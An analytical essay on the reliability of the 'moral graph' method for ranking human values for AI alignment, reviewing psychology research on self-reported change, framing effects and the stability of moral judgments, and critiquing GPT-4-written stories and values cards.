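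Part of this gap may come from the measurements, because subtracting one noisy score from another gives an even noisier result. If a test has a reliability of r, and scores on the two occasions correlate at c and vary equally, the reliability of the change between them is

(r − c) / (1 − c)

Suppose the test's reliability is 0.8 and scores four years apart correlate at 0.7. The reliability of the measured change is then only 0.33. Even if every student knew exactly how much they had changed, their impressions would correlate with measured change at no more than about 0.58, the square root of 0.33. With these invented figures, correcting for noise in the tests would raise a correlation of 0.22 to about 0.38. People may know more about their own changes than the raw results suggest, but still not very much.

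If people's impressions of how they have changed are accurate, others who know them well should notice the same changes. In *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits*, college students and people close to them agreed well about what the students were like at the start of the study. But the students' reports did not correlate significantly with the other person's on any of 17 measures of change.

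Agreement between perceived and measured change is also weakest where it would be most useful for ranking values. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* compared people's impressions of how they change over a lifetime with averages from studies that had measured personality at different ages. The impressions followed the measured averages for emotional stability, openness to experience and two aspects of extraversion. They did not follow the averages for either of the two traits closest to moral character, which are agreeableness (including kindness and cooperation) and conscientiousness (including a sense of duty).

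The Covid-19 pandemic allowed psychologists to study moral qualities more directly, because some people had taken a character test shortly before it. Gander and Wagner (2021), in *Character Growth Following Collective Life Events*, asked 366 German-speaking adults whether the first wave had changed them on 24 strengths such as kindness, fairness and bravery. Participants reported changes in most of the strengths, but when some of them retook the test, their scores had risen for only two, humility and prudence. The retested group may have been too small for slight increases in the others to show, but participants still reported more changes than the test detected.

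Wisdom may not grow as readily after hardship as people suppose. In *None the wiser*, Dorfman, Moscovitch and colleagues (2021) questioned 499 people four times over a year about adversity in their lives and how they thought about it. They examined whether people looked back on an event from a distance, as an observer might, or relived it from the inside. PsyPost's *Longitudinal study examines the effects of adversity on wise reasoning* (2022) reports that a distanced view of conflicts with other people helped to sustain wisdom over time, which is a more modest achievement than gaining it. One of the researchers told PsyPost that they had not measured how wise participants were before the study began, and that growth might take longer than a year. Their results therefore can't rule out that hardship makes some people wiser in the long run.

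Real improvement does occur. Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann (2018) combined 122 studies that had followed more than 98,000 people over time. Self-esteem, relationships and people's sense of mastery over their lives tended to improve after major events, both good and bad. But people's reports are a poor guide to who improved.

People can miss real improvements in themselves as well as imagine false ones. *Helpers' Self-Assessment Biases Before and after Helping Skills Training* describes a course for people learning to support others in conversation. The trainees' skills improved on objective measures, but their own ratings of those skills did not. After the course, they also rated the sessions they led lower than the people they were helping did. Perhaps the course taught them to notice faults they used to overlook. A parent who has become wiser may likewise notice more of her mistakes, and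 so be slower to say she has improved than a parent who has learned nothing.

### The end-of-history illusion

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The end of history illusion*, asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed in the past decade, how much they expected them to change in the next, or both. Young, middle-aged and older people all believed that they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future.

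People under this illusion can still be right that their own values have improved. A mother's values may improve when she replaces discipline with curiosity at 35, and again at 45 when she finds something better than curiosity. Her mistake at 35 would be to think that her values could not improve further. A developer who trains a model on the values at the end of a moral graph's chains could make the same mistake, since the last card in a chain may only be the wisest value participants have found so far.

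The finding rests on a comparison between forecasts and memories. Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that it would be more convincing with data on how much people had really changed. Suppose 30-year-olds expect to move two points on some scale over the next ten years, while 40-year-olds remember having moved four. If people really move four points in that decade, the 30-year-olds are underestimating their future change. If they really move two, the forecasts are correct and the 40-year-olds are exaggerating their past change. If critics are right that people exaggerate their past change, there would be no illusion about the future, but there would be reason to doubt people's reports of how their own values have changed, which depend on the same kind of memory.

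Harris and Busseri tested the forecasts in 2019 with data from American adults who had rated their life satisfaction over many years. They found that most people had predicted their future satisfaction accurately or had expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, replied that average trends had misled Harris and Busseri. If half the people in a sample become happier and the other half less happy, the average may stay the same even though everyone has changed. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, stood by their conclusion that most people do not expect too little change. Life satisfaction depends a good deal on circumstances, such as losing a job, so settling this dispute would not show how well people foresee or remember changes in their values.

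### How often would a report of improvement be true?

Suppose 100 parents move from discipline to curiosity and 30 of them really become wiser. Of those 30, 90% say that they improved, which makes 27 true reports. Of the other 70, 60% say the same, which makes 42 false ones. The chance that a report is true is therefore

27 / (27 + 42) ≈ 39%

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for changes in values. They show that most people who have improved can report it even when most reports of improvement are wrong. If 30% of the parents have improved, a parent who reports improvement has only a 39% chance of being right. Reports of no improvement are more informative in this example, because only three of the 31 parents who make them have improved. But they become less informative if more of the improved parents fail to notice the change, as some trainees in the helping course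 did. If only 70% of the parents who had become wiser said so, a report of improvement would be right 33% of the time, barely above the 30% expected without any report.

Researchers could learn more from such reports by comparing changes in opposite directions. Suppose that half of the parents who move from discipline to curiosity become wiser, but only a tenth of those who move the other way do, and that people report gains at the same rates as before. Then 75% of the first group and 63% of the second will say that they improved. Someone who heard only from the second group would conclude that most people gain by returning to discipline, while someone who heard from both could see that parents who moved to curiosity became wiser more often. This works only if people who have not improved are equally likely to claim a gain in either direction, but parents who adopt a fashionable value may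 be quicker to call the change growth.

Interviews with people who changed their values are likely to miss those who later changed back. Imagine that 100 parents try curiosity and 40 go back to discipline within a year. A researcher then interviews the 60 who still live by curiosity, and 50 of them call the change a gain. That is 83% of the parents interviewed, but only 50% of everyone who made the change if none of the 40 who went back would agree. Those 40 are hard to find because by then they look like parents who have always believed in discipline. If their memories work like those of the students in the busing study, some of them may believe they always have. A study that followed all 100 parents from the start would include them.

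The date of the interview matters for a similar reason. Some trauma survivors report less growth as time passes. If a chatbot collects a father's story a month after he adopts a new way of raising children, it may record enthusiasm that he loses by the following year.

### When the memory is wrong but the gain is real

A defender of own-change reports can reply that people may be wrong about where they started and still be right that they improved. Suppose a father says he used to care only about his son's marks, but his old letters show that he also worried about whether the boy was happy. He has exaggerated the change. But if following the boy's interests serves both his marks and his happiness better than drilling him did, the father is still wiser than he was. Building a moral graph requires knowing which value is wiser, and an accurate account of the father's past is useful only as far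 as it helps with that.

This reply works for small errors of memory but is weaker for large ones, because the father's testimony was supposed to carry special weight since he had lived by both values. If he now remembers discipline as nothing but an obsession with marks, he is comparing curiosity with a caricature of discipline. Taylor's standard was that people who have gained in wisdom can explain why their earlier view seemed right. Hindsight bias makes this harder because it hides the reasons they found that view sensible.

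A harsh judgment about the past may also reflect what a person has learned since. Someone who learns what good listening involves may realise that she was never as good a listener as she thought. If she rated herself seven out of ten at the time and now rates her past self four, she may be correcting the first rating. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* makes a related complaint, that happiness researchers tend to dismiss evidence that people's standards have shifted by attributing it to bias.

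Changed standards do not explain all the results. Wolfe and Williams asked students to repeat the number they had circled before, a question with a correct answer. A student could decide that her old belief was foolish and still remember what it was. In the study-skills experiment, the course did not improve the grades of the students who thought it had helped them.

### Judging someone else's transition

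People who judge a story about a stranger's change in values have no reason to belittle an earlier self or justify a sacrifice. Their judgments therefore avoid some of the errors that affect people's reports of their own changes. Wilson and Ross expected people to see less improvement in others than in themselves, which supports this. However, people judging a stranger may still favour whichever value they hold now.

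The change people report in themselves may be smaller than it seems. Gander and Wagner also asked their participants about a close friend or relative, hoping these ratings would be less flattering. Participants reported that the other person had also changed on most of the 24 strengths. Either they wanted to think well of people close to them, or they assumed that anyone who had lived through a pandemic must have grown.

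Real stories would reduce the advantage further, because if the father tells a reader that he cared only about marks, she has no way to know about the letters. She can judge his story without any vanity of her own and still be misled by his faulty memory.

Hindsight bias affects judgments about other people almost as much as judgments about oneself. In Fischhoff's third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know how each passage ended, had rated the possible endings. Knowing an ending still raised their guesses by 8.7 points. The astronomy story in the moral graph trial also has an ending, which favours curiosity. If GPT-4 had written that the narrator drifted from one hobby to the next and finished nothing, participants might have found that equally predictable and said the narrator had been wiser before.

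## What besides wisdom can make a value seem wiser?

A participant who says that the narrator of the astronomy story became wiser may have recognised a real improvement. But she may also have agreed with the narrator because she already preferred curiosity to discipline, or been persuaded by the way the story was written. A researcher can't tell from her answer alone which of these explains it.

### Approving of the change

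Many people believe that everyone has a true self, a deepest and most essential part that their behaviour may or may not express. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found in *Value Judgments and the True Self* that people's ideas about someone else's true self depend on what they themselves approve of. In one experiment, 130 participants were more likely to attribute a change in a person to that person's true self if the change was morally good. In another, 201 participants' own moral values influenced what they took a stranger's true self to be.

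Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both experiments with 803 Americans. Participants imagined someone "different from you in almost every way" who had changed for better or worse. They said whether the change came from the person's true self or from a surface self, meaning things learned from society or other people. For changes concerning alcoholism, 65% chose the true self when the person improved and 35% when the person got worse. For a parent, the figures were 72% and 63%. One case clearly went the other way, with 44% choosing the true self when a boss improved and 59% when a boss got worse. Perhaps people suspect that a boss who becomes nicer is following company policy.

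The political experiment is more relevant to the moral graph. Four of the strangers changed in a conservative direction, for example from atheist to religious or from unpatriotic to patriotic, and four changed in a liberal direction, for example from sexist to egalitarian or from denying global warming to supporting the environment. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how strongly they agreed that something deep within the stranger had always called the stranger to the new way of life, and that this true self had then emerged.

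| Participants | Average rating of liberal changes | Average rating of conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 160 independents | 5.75 | 5.64 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Liberals and conservatives each saw more of the true self in changes towards their own views. Their ratings were 1.74 points apart on the conservative changes and 0.54 apart on the liberal ones. The gap on the liberal changes may be smaller because one of them was from greed to generosity, which most conservatives also welcome. The political effect explained 35% of the relevant variation in ratings, compared with about 4% in the original experiment.

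Participants in these experiments didn't judge wisdom, so the experiments don't show that people would judge the moral graph's stories the same way. But judging wisdom is close to what the participants did. Klingefjord and colleagues write that someone who moves from discipline to curiosity would probably believe this clarified "what was really important to them all along". Readers will find that easier to believe if they think people are curious deep down than if they think people are lazy deep down.

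Even the choice between discipline and curiosity is related to politics. The American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, asks whether it is more important for a child to have curiosity or good manners. Political scientists use the answer as one sign of how much a person values authority, and people who choose good manners tend to be more conservative.

People who approve of a value can also be right that it is wiser. If curiosity really is the better value, people who understand this will approve of it and correctly judge that the narrator became wiser. But the question about wisdom was supposed to reveal something that a vote would miss. If participants call a change wise whenever they like the value it leads to, the moral graph records their preferences, as a vote would.

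### Thinking well of one's own values

People may also judge their own values too kindly because they think well of themselves. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) asked Americans and others online to rate themselves and the average person on 30 traits, from one to seven. Participants' mean rating for honesty was 5.93 for themselves and 4.44 for the average person. For fairness, the ratings were 5.94 and 4.51.

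Some of this gap is reasonable. People know less about strangers than about themselves, so they have grounds to put strangers nearer the middle of the scale. To allow for this, Tappin and McKay measured how closely each participant's view of themselves resembled everybody else's. This gives a formula for what a sensible person would guess about others. For the moral traits, it is

guess about the average person = 0.85 × own rating + 0.61

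Someone who rates her own honesty at 5.93 should therefore rate the average person's at about 5.65. Participants guessed more than a point lower. Nearly all of the 270 people in the main analysis inflated their moral qualities more than uncertainty about others could justify, and this unjustified inflation was greater for moral qualities than for competence or sociability.

This shows that people's high opinion of themselves doesn't fit with their low opinion of others, since most of those others describe themselves just as favourably. It doesn't show how honest anyone is. Feeling superior also isn't a reliable sign of behaving better. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* cites research in which such feelings were unrelated to how far people trusted others or acted in a trustworthy way in games. It also cites studies in which people who had gained a feeling of moral superiority by criticising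 someone behaved more morally in the next task.

A participant in the moral graph trial who believes she is more moral than most people has a reason to think her own values are wiser than most. She sees a story that ends with her value as a stranger catching up with her, whereas accepting a story that moves from her value to another means accepting that she has something to learn. The software chose stories close to each participant's own value, so many participants must have seen one of these two kinds of story.

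### Republicans and Democrats who agreed

One of the trial's results counts against the idea that people simply approved of their own side's values. The Meaning Alignment Institute found Republicans and Democrats who had put forward different values but each judged the same third value wiser than their own. If a sense of moral superiority or party loyalty had determined every answer, they would not have ranked another value above their own and agreed on it with someone from the other party.

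However, the institute's search for examples would find some agreement between the parties even if nobody paid attention to the values. Suppose six Republicans and six Democrats each read a story that moves from their own value to the same third one, and each has a 60% chance of saying yes regardless of what the story is about. They form 36 pairs with one member from each party, and both people would say yes in about 13 of them (36 × 0.6 × 0.6). The search would count all 13 as agreement.

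The wording of the cards could also produce agreement. According to the institute, its chatbot usually looks beneath a rule or slogan for "a relatable, more universal value that many would agree with". On abortion, for example, the chatbot might move from the advice to talk to a local religious leader to the value of having wise mentors, and from the slogan "Her body, her choice" to something about acknowledging that people have to live with their decisions. The institute concludes that disagreement about values is partly an illusion created by ideology.

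These two values are compatible, since a girl can talk to a mentor and still acknowledge that she will live with the consequences. But the main dispute about abortion is whether a fetus has a right to life that outweighs the woman's choice, and neither value addresses it. People may agree about the cards because the interview uncovered what they really care about, or because it removed the subject they disagree about. The institute also admits that some rules don't rest on any value. In those cases, the chatbot tends to find something else that matters to the person, so the card may have little to do with the view they came to express.

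The institute and Klingefjord and colleagues can reply that the cards are more specific than ordinary value words. Klingefjord and colleagues' paper splits honesty into three cards: matching claims to the evidence, speaking so that others don't misunderstand, and noticing whether one's words feel true. Two people who both say they value honesty might discover from these cards that they mean different things by it.

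But a card can be clear about what to consider and leave open what to conclude. "Faith-anchored personal growth", for example, gives weight to a person's conscience. A devout Baptist may expect a girl who consults her conscience to conclude that abortion is wrong, while a secular reader may expect her to make up her own mind. Both can call the card wise, but they will disagree about what ChatGPT should write in its answer.

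Some cards are also more attractively written than others. All four items on the discipline card repeat the word "discipline" or "disciplined", and they list things like strategies for instilling it. The curiosity card includes moments when someone's eyes light up. One could write an equally appealing card for discipline, with items such as "moments when a child keeps going after wanting to stop" and "the pride of finishing something difficult". If participants then preferred discipline, their original judgment would have depended a good deal on the writing.

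### The astronomy story in reverse

The stories may also make a value seem wiser, because GPT-4 had to write each one as a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues list the model's influence on participants among the limitations of their method. The instructions that led to the astronomy story consist of three questions about the two values, and they would work just as well in the other direction. The table answers the questions both ways, but the answers in the right-hand column are invented.

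| Question | GPT-4's answer, from discipline to curiosity | An answer from curiosity to discipline |
|---|---|---|
| What were both values really about? | Achievement and personal growth | Achievement and personal growth |
| What became clearer about the first value? | Curiosity can drive growth more powerfully than discipline alone | Discipline can carry a person through the dull stretches where curiosity alone gives out |
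| How did the items on the first card change? | The sense of achievement from following one's curiosity can be more fulfilling than that from disciplined actions | Eyes light up more often once practice has taught a person what to look for |

From the right-hand answers, one can write a story to match the original:

> I used to believe that curiosity was the key to success. I followed whatever caught my interest, but I kept giving up when things got difficult and had little to show for my enthusiasm. Then a friend who also loves astronomy told me that she sketches the same part of the sky every clear night, even when she would rather stay in. I tried it for a month. By the third week I was seeing things I had always missed, and I couldn't wait to get back outside. I no longer had to wait for inspiration. I realised that a steady routine can lead to deeper and more lasting personal growth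 and achievement.

Like the original, the reverse story has an old belief that leads to disappointment, a chat with a friend, a happy discovery and a lesson, and its narrator no longer needs the old value. A language model that can write one of these stories can write the other, so a story that sounds like a gain in wisdom is no evidence that its new value is wiser than its old one.

People might still find the reverse story less convincing. If so, the difference between their answers to the two stories would be evidence about the values, and an experiment could measure it by showing people both. Some changes probably wouldn't look wise to most people in any story, such as a father learning to enjoy humiliating his son. The stories are most likely to sway people when both values are decent and the choice between them is close, which is also when a developer most needs guidance.

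The Meaning Alignment Institute hopes that a superintelligent AI could one day propose wiser values for humans to check. It writes that this would require moral reasoning that is "hard to counterfeit", meaning that the AI can't produce convincing arguments for any change it likes. The reverse story suggests that stories of this kind already fail this condition, at least for discipline and curiosity.

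The language model's choice of which value is wiser may also depend on presentation. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on moral conflicts, varying how each conflict was told but not its substance. Superficial changes made relatively little difference, but a change in point of view often altered the models' verdicts. In the moral graph trial, GPT-4 reasoned about the values in the first person, as someone who had already moved from one value to the other.

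### An objection the chatbot missed

The participants' values had passed through a language model even before the stories. Meaning Labs' *Our Tech*, a description of the interview and the values cards, says the interviewer checks that it isn't "incepting values in people's minds" or settling for one that "just sounds good". We can look at the published conversation with the Christian woman who opposed abortion to see how well such checks work.

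The woman told the chatbot that she would have had an abortion in college because she was mostly concerned about herself. She most remembered being scared and worried then, and she hadn't fully considered the outcome of her actions. She said she had since matured in her faith, changed her mind about being pro-choice, and now thought about how others would feel.

The chatbot replied that she pays attention to her feelings of fear and worry when she makes decisions. She had described those feelings as part of a time when she thought badly, but the chatbot presented them as part of how she thinks well, and she didn't correct it. When it asked whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident and more aligned with her values, she confirmed this in nearly the same words. Her card mentions feelings of "loyalty and blessing", although she never wrote either word.

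She did object to ChatGPT supporting religions other than her own. The chatbot answered that ChatGPT would respect other users' beliefs as well, which was what she objected to. When she said no, the chatbot narrowed the question to her own conversations with ChatGPT. She repeated that she agreed only for fellow Christians, and the chatbot thanked her for her thoughtfulness and ended the interview.

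Many people would reject her view, and a developer may have good reasons not to act on it. But if the interview turns her view into a general respect for religion, the graph will understate the participants' disagreement. Her case also shows a limit on the chatbot's influence, because she kept the belief she cared about most and repeated it three times.

Her interview also contains a real transition. She went from thinking mainly of herself to thinking of others, and from supporting abortion rights to opposing abortion, and she described this as growing up. If asked, some of the people who judged the stories would have called her wiser and others less wise, and whether they approved of the outcome would probably have influenced many of them. But they judged invented stories about the cards instead, and her own change of mind did not become an edge.

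### Going along with the question

When people answer yes-or-no questions, they tend to agree more than their opinions warrant, which survey researchers call acquiescence. *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (Schuman and Presser, 1981) describes an American survey experiment in which about 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. In a comparable group, about 57% agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. The figures add up to 117%, so apparently at least 17% of people would have agreed with whichever statement they were given.

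*Question and Questionnaire Design* (Krosnick and Presser, 2010) reports that across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, while only 42% disagreed with its opposite. People may agree out of politeness, or because they think of reasons for a statement first and stop before reaching the reasons against it.

A story judgment also invites a yes. Participants read about someone who believes they have learned something, and then say whether that person became wiser. If t is the share of people who really think so, and a is the share of the others who say yes anyway, then

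share of yeses = t + a(1 − t)

Suppose 45% of people think that moving from discipline to curiosity is a gain, 55% think the reverse move is, and one in ten people who don't think a move is a gain say that it is. Both stories then get a majority, with 50.5% for the astronomy story and 59.5% for the reverse. Someone who tested only the astronomy story would draw an edge from discipline to curiosity, although most people think discipline is wiser. The simple majority rule in the 2024 paper would not prevent this error, but the stricter rule in the 2023 report might, because a substantial minority would probably say that the narrator had become less wise.

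The order in which people see things can matter too. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites evidence that both the order of scenarios and the wording of a question shift people's moral judgments. Its tests of language models present every pair of situations in both orders to guard against order effects. In the moral graph trial, the old value was on the left and the supposedly wiser one on the right.

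In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) got people to defend answers they had never given, which is a much bigger step than agreeing with a question. They gave 160 people in Sweden a questionnaire with 12 statements on a clipboard. One group saw general moral principles, and the other saw statements about current issues such as government surveillance of the internet. Participants marked how far they agreed with each statement. When they turned the page, glue on the back of the clipboard pulled away a slip of paper and exposed two of the statements, reworded to mean the opposite. The participants' own marks were still beside them.

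The researchers then asked participants to read some of their answers aloud and explain them, including the two reversed ones. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and 53% argued clearly, at least once, for the opposite of their original answer. Participants who had given stronger answers were more likely to notice the reversals.

This is a reason for caution about the very high approval of the values cards. Participants liked a card that the chatbot had written about them, but many people in Hall and colleagues' experiment were also satisfied with a view they had rejected minutes earlier. Some of them may have noticed the change and been too embarrassed to object, but participants who were shown a values card may be equally reluctant to argue with a polite chatbot. The Christian woman fits this pattern, since she let the small changes pass and objected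 to the one that contradicted her faith.

### Sounding wise

Some sentences seem deep although they mean nothing. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (2015), Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues had a computer randomly combine fashionable words into grammatical sentences. One result was "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty." In their first study, about 280 Canadian students rated ten such sentences from one (not at all profound) to five (very profound). The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and 27% of students gave the sentences an average rating of three or more.

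People who did better on tests of analytic thinking gave the empty sentences lower ratings, and in later studies participants rated plain statements of fact as much less profound than those sentences. The astronomy story, unlike the empty sentences, makes a claim about motivation that may well be true. But its last sentence, about personal growth that is "more enjoyable and sustainable", would make almost any story sound wiser. The reverse story ends in a similar way, and the ending works just as well there.

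People also think highly of moral advice from language models. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) used 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the *New York Times*. About 900 Americans rated advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model than the one in the moral graph trial, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. In another study, about 500 people preferred an earlier model's explanations of moral judgments to those of ordinary Americans.

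People may have rated the advice highly because it was better, since a model trained on many moral arguments may be good at covering what matters in a dilemma. Or the advice may only have been smoother and more tactful. The ratings can't show which, and the same problem arises when people like a values card. The ratings do suggest that when GPT-4 writes both the cards and the stories, participants will be inclined to judge its writing favorably.

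A story can change the ranking by swaying only a few readers. If 47% of people would say yes without the story and it moves opinion by five points, 52% say yes and the edge enters the graph. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) cites psychological research in which values conveyed through a story could persuade people more than explicit moral instruction. The lessons readers draw depend on the stories they already know from their culture, and Americans have heard many in which someone stops forcing themselves and follows a passion.

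Approval and presentation distort a ranking of values in different ways. Liberals and conservatives often approve of opposite changes, so some of their errors offset each other in a balanced group. A well-written story promoting curiosity, however, pushes both groups in the same direction.

### When a story gives good reasons

Klingefjord and colleagues have a good reply to much of this. Few people have thought about whether discipline or curiosity is wiser, so a bare comparison would collect their first impressions. A story gives them reasons to consider. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this with deliberative democracy, in which citizens learn from one another before they vote. People need to be open to argument to judge wisdom well. If a mother reads that constant routines can leave a person exhausted, remembers that this happened to her son and changes her mind, the story has persuaded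 her without biasing her.

This is right about the parts of a story that readers can check. The mother knows whether routines exhausted her son, and she can ask herself whether he works longer at things he enjoys, so a reader who is moved by the exhaustion may be responding to a reason. She can't check other parts, such as the narrator's happy ending, which GPT-4 made up. That ending is no more evidence for curiosity than the third week of stargazing in the reverse story is for discipline, and a reader who is moved by it is responding to how GPT-4 wrote the story.

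The moral graph trial also differed from deliberation because participants heard only one side. They heard one narrator, who had already decided, whereas in a citizens' assembly someone who thinks that children need structure can say so. A juror who hears only the prosecution may weigh every reason carefully and still convict an innocent man. If she also heard the defence, her verdict would deserve more trust, even if it stayed the same.

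## Do people give the same moral judgment twice?

A mother who says today that the narrator of the astronomy story became wiser may say the opposite next month, without having learned anything in between. If many people did this, an edge in the moral graph would depend partly on the day the researchers asked. Psychologists measure this instability by asking the same people the same moral question more than once, and have done so with life-and-death dilemmas, choices between hospital patients, and general statements about right and wrong.

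### The same dilemmas a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which someone can save several lives by sacrificing one. In one, a man on a pier can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a sixth. In another, a surgeon can kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it. They rated the same dilemmas again 6 to 8 days later, with the characters renamed so that participants would be less likely to remember the dilemmas.

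The two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.66. On a typical dilemma, 49% of participants gave a different number the second time, and 14% changed their verdict on whether the person should act. Those who changed their verdict moved by an average of 3.6 points, over half the length of the scale, so most of these changes were more than small shifts around the midpoint.

These changes were spread across many participants. Fifty-four percent changed their verdict on at least one of the six dilemmas, but only about 5% did so on three or more.

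Judgments about a dilemma can also look stable on one measure and less stable on the other. Only 8% of participants changed their verdict about the surgeon, the lowest share for any dilemma, yet the correlation for that dilemma was 0.61, below average. Most people probably thought the surgeon should not kill his patient, and when nearly everyone gives a similar rating, a few changes are enough to lower the correlation. A researcher who wants to know how often an edge would change direction should therefore look at changes of verdict as well as correlations.

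### Choosing who gets a kidney

Developers often collect moral judgments by asking people to choose between two options. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested how stable such choices are. They asked Americans which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in traits such as years of life they would gain, time spent waiting and whether anyone depended on them. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a new order. The researchers analysed answers from 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

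When the choice was easy, participants chose the same patient at least 99% of the time. On the four pairs of patients that divided participants, 10% to 14% of answers differed from the participant's usual choice. Boerstler and colleagues put the instability on controversial pairs at 10% to 18%.

Carelessness does not seem to explain this. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice before continuing, and they corrected fewer than 2% of their answers to the repeated pairs. They also took longer on answers that went against their usual choice. For one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds on those answers and 9.1 seconds on the others.

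The better explanation is that participants found some choices close. The researchers used all of each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each detail, then used those weights to calculate a total score for each patient. The closer the two scores, the less stable the person's answers were. The number of details on which the patients differed had no clear effect.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people over three to five sessions each. Each repeated pair came up twice per session. Depending on the pair, 6% to 20% of answers went against the participant's usual choice. Answers were again less stable when the choice was difficult for that person and when people took longer over it, and also among people who took more details into account. Of the 1,410 people who started, only these 404 passed the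 attention checks and completed at least three sessions. People who drop out or stop paying attention may well be less consistent, so these percentages could be higher for the general public.

The percentages for kidneys are not directly comparable with those for the dilemmas, because the studies measured instability differently. Suppose a woman chooses patient A on eight days out of ten. The kidney researchers would call her 80% stable and 20% unstable, but two of her ten answers picked at random would conflict 36% of the time. In the dilemma study, 14% of participants gave conflicting verdicts on two occasions. A figure of 14% in the kidney studies would therefore mean more instability than the same figure in the dilemma study.

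The results are reassuring about easy questions, such as whether patience with a child is wiser than cruelty, but a developer doesn't need to survey 500 people to answer those. Developers need help with pairs such as discipline and curiosity, where many people will see merit in both. Boerstler and colleagues describe the same problem in decisions about which patient should receive a kidney. Choices between closely matched patients reveal the most about how a person weighs one consideration against another, but people make them least consistently.

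Some of this inconsistency may be harmless. A person who thinks two patients have equally strong claims can pick a different one each day without changing her view. If two values are on a par in Chang's sense, a participant forced to say which is wiser may answer more or less at random. Participants in the moral graph trial could say they were not sure, which would remove some of this noise if people used the option whenever they saw no difference.

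### Did people learn something between sessions?

People sometimes have a good reason to change their answer. A mother might judge the astronomy story, talk to her son's teacher, and judge it differently a week later because she now understands why he avoids his homework. Proponents of the moral graph want to capture this kind of learning, so they should not treat every changed answer as an error.

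Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of learning in three ways, using a third round of answers from 241 of their participants. They first checked whether changes lasted, as one would expect if people had found a good reason to change. The changes generally did not last. In a master's thesis on the same answers, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) calculates that people who had changed their verdict on a dilemma between the first and second rounds had more than seven times the odds of changing it again by the third, which returned them to the side they had started on.

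The thesis also includes a figure that allows a rough estimate of how much of the change was temporary. For each point that a participant moved in one interval, they tended to move about 0.39 points the other way in the other interval. If people had fixed opinions and only random noise affected their ratings, the expected figure would be 0.5, because an unusually high rating in the second round would raise the first change and lower the second by the same amount. If every change were permanent and unrelated to the next one, the figure would be zero. In a simple model that combines the two,

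expected figure = ½ × share of the variation in changes that is temporary

A figure of 0.39 therefore suggests that nearly four-fifths of the variation was temporary.

The second test was whether reflective people changed their verdicts more often. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking did not. Enjoying mental effort and doing well on a test of careful reasoning were only weakly related to changing verdicts, and in opposite directions.

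Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked participants whether they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them with someone. Sixteen percent said they had. These people accounted for only about 19% of the changed verdicts, and some of them had not changed any of their ratings.

Each test has weaknesses. Someone might change her mind for a good reason and then change it back for a better one. People often fail to notice that their beliefs have changed, as the students in the spanking experiment did, so the true figure may be higher than 19%. But a seventh of participants are unlikely to have found an important new argument about sharks within a week, and all three tests support the same conclusion.

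The kidney choices are harder to interpret. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session to estimate which details the person was relying on. A person's models differed slightly more when more time had passed between sessions, as one would expect if people were gradually changing how they decide. The 153 least consistent participants kept changing how much weight they gave to each detail. The 196 with the most stable answers tended to rely more and more on whatever they considered most important.

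The stable participants may have learned what they value. After hundreds of choices, a person might realise that years of life gained matter most to her. Or she might have grown tired and started to look at only one line of the description. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a record of choices cannot show which of these happened, and that researchers need to ask people about their reasons.

That conclusion supports an important part of the moral graph, since a values card records what a person pays attention to when choosing. But people's accounts of their reasons may be inaccurate too. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who completed all five sessions how much each detail had influenced them, then compared the replies with weights estimated from their choices. The gap was largest among people with stable answers, apparently because they named more details than they used. The differences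 between groups were only just statistically significant and disappeared when participants ranked the details instead of scoring them. Still, there was no sign that consistent people were better at explaining their choices.

Unstable answers also make it harder to train an AI on a person's judgments. Keswani and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict each participant's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent. When they instead trained GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points.

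Some of this extra error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict a choice made almost at random. But for the least consistent group, the errors also usually grew with time after training. Random choices would not become harder to predict over time, so these people's ways of deciding had probably changed. A developer would then have to choose between their earlier and later judgments, and would need to know whether the people had learned something or become tired.

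### The same question in different words

People may also answer differently when researchers reword a question. For example, they may judge a policy differently if they read how many lives it will save instead of how many people will die. McDonald et al. (2021) combined 146 experiments on such moral judgments and found an average difference of half a standard deviation between people who read the positive wording and those who read the negative one.

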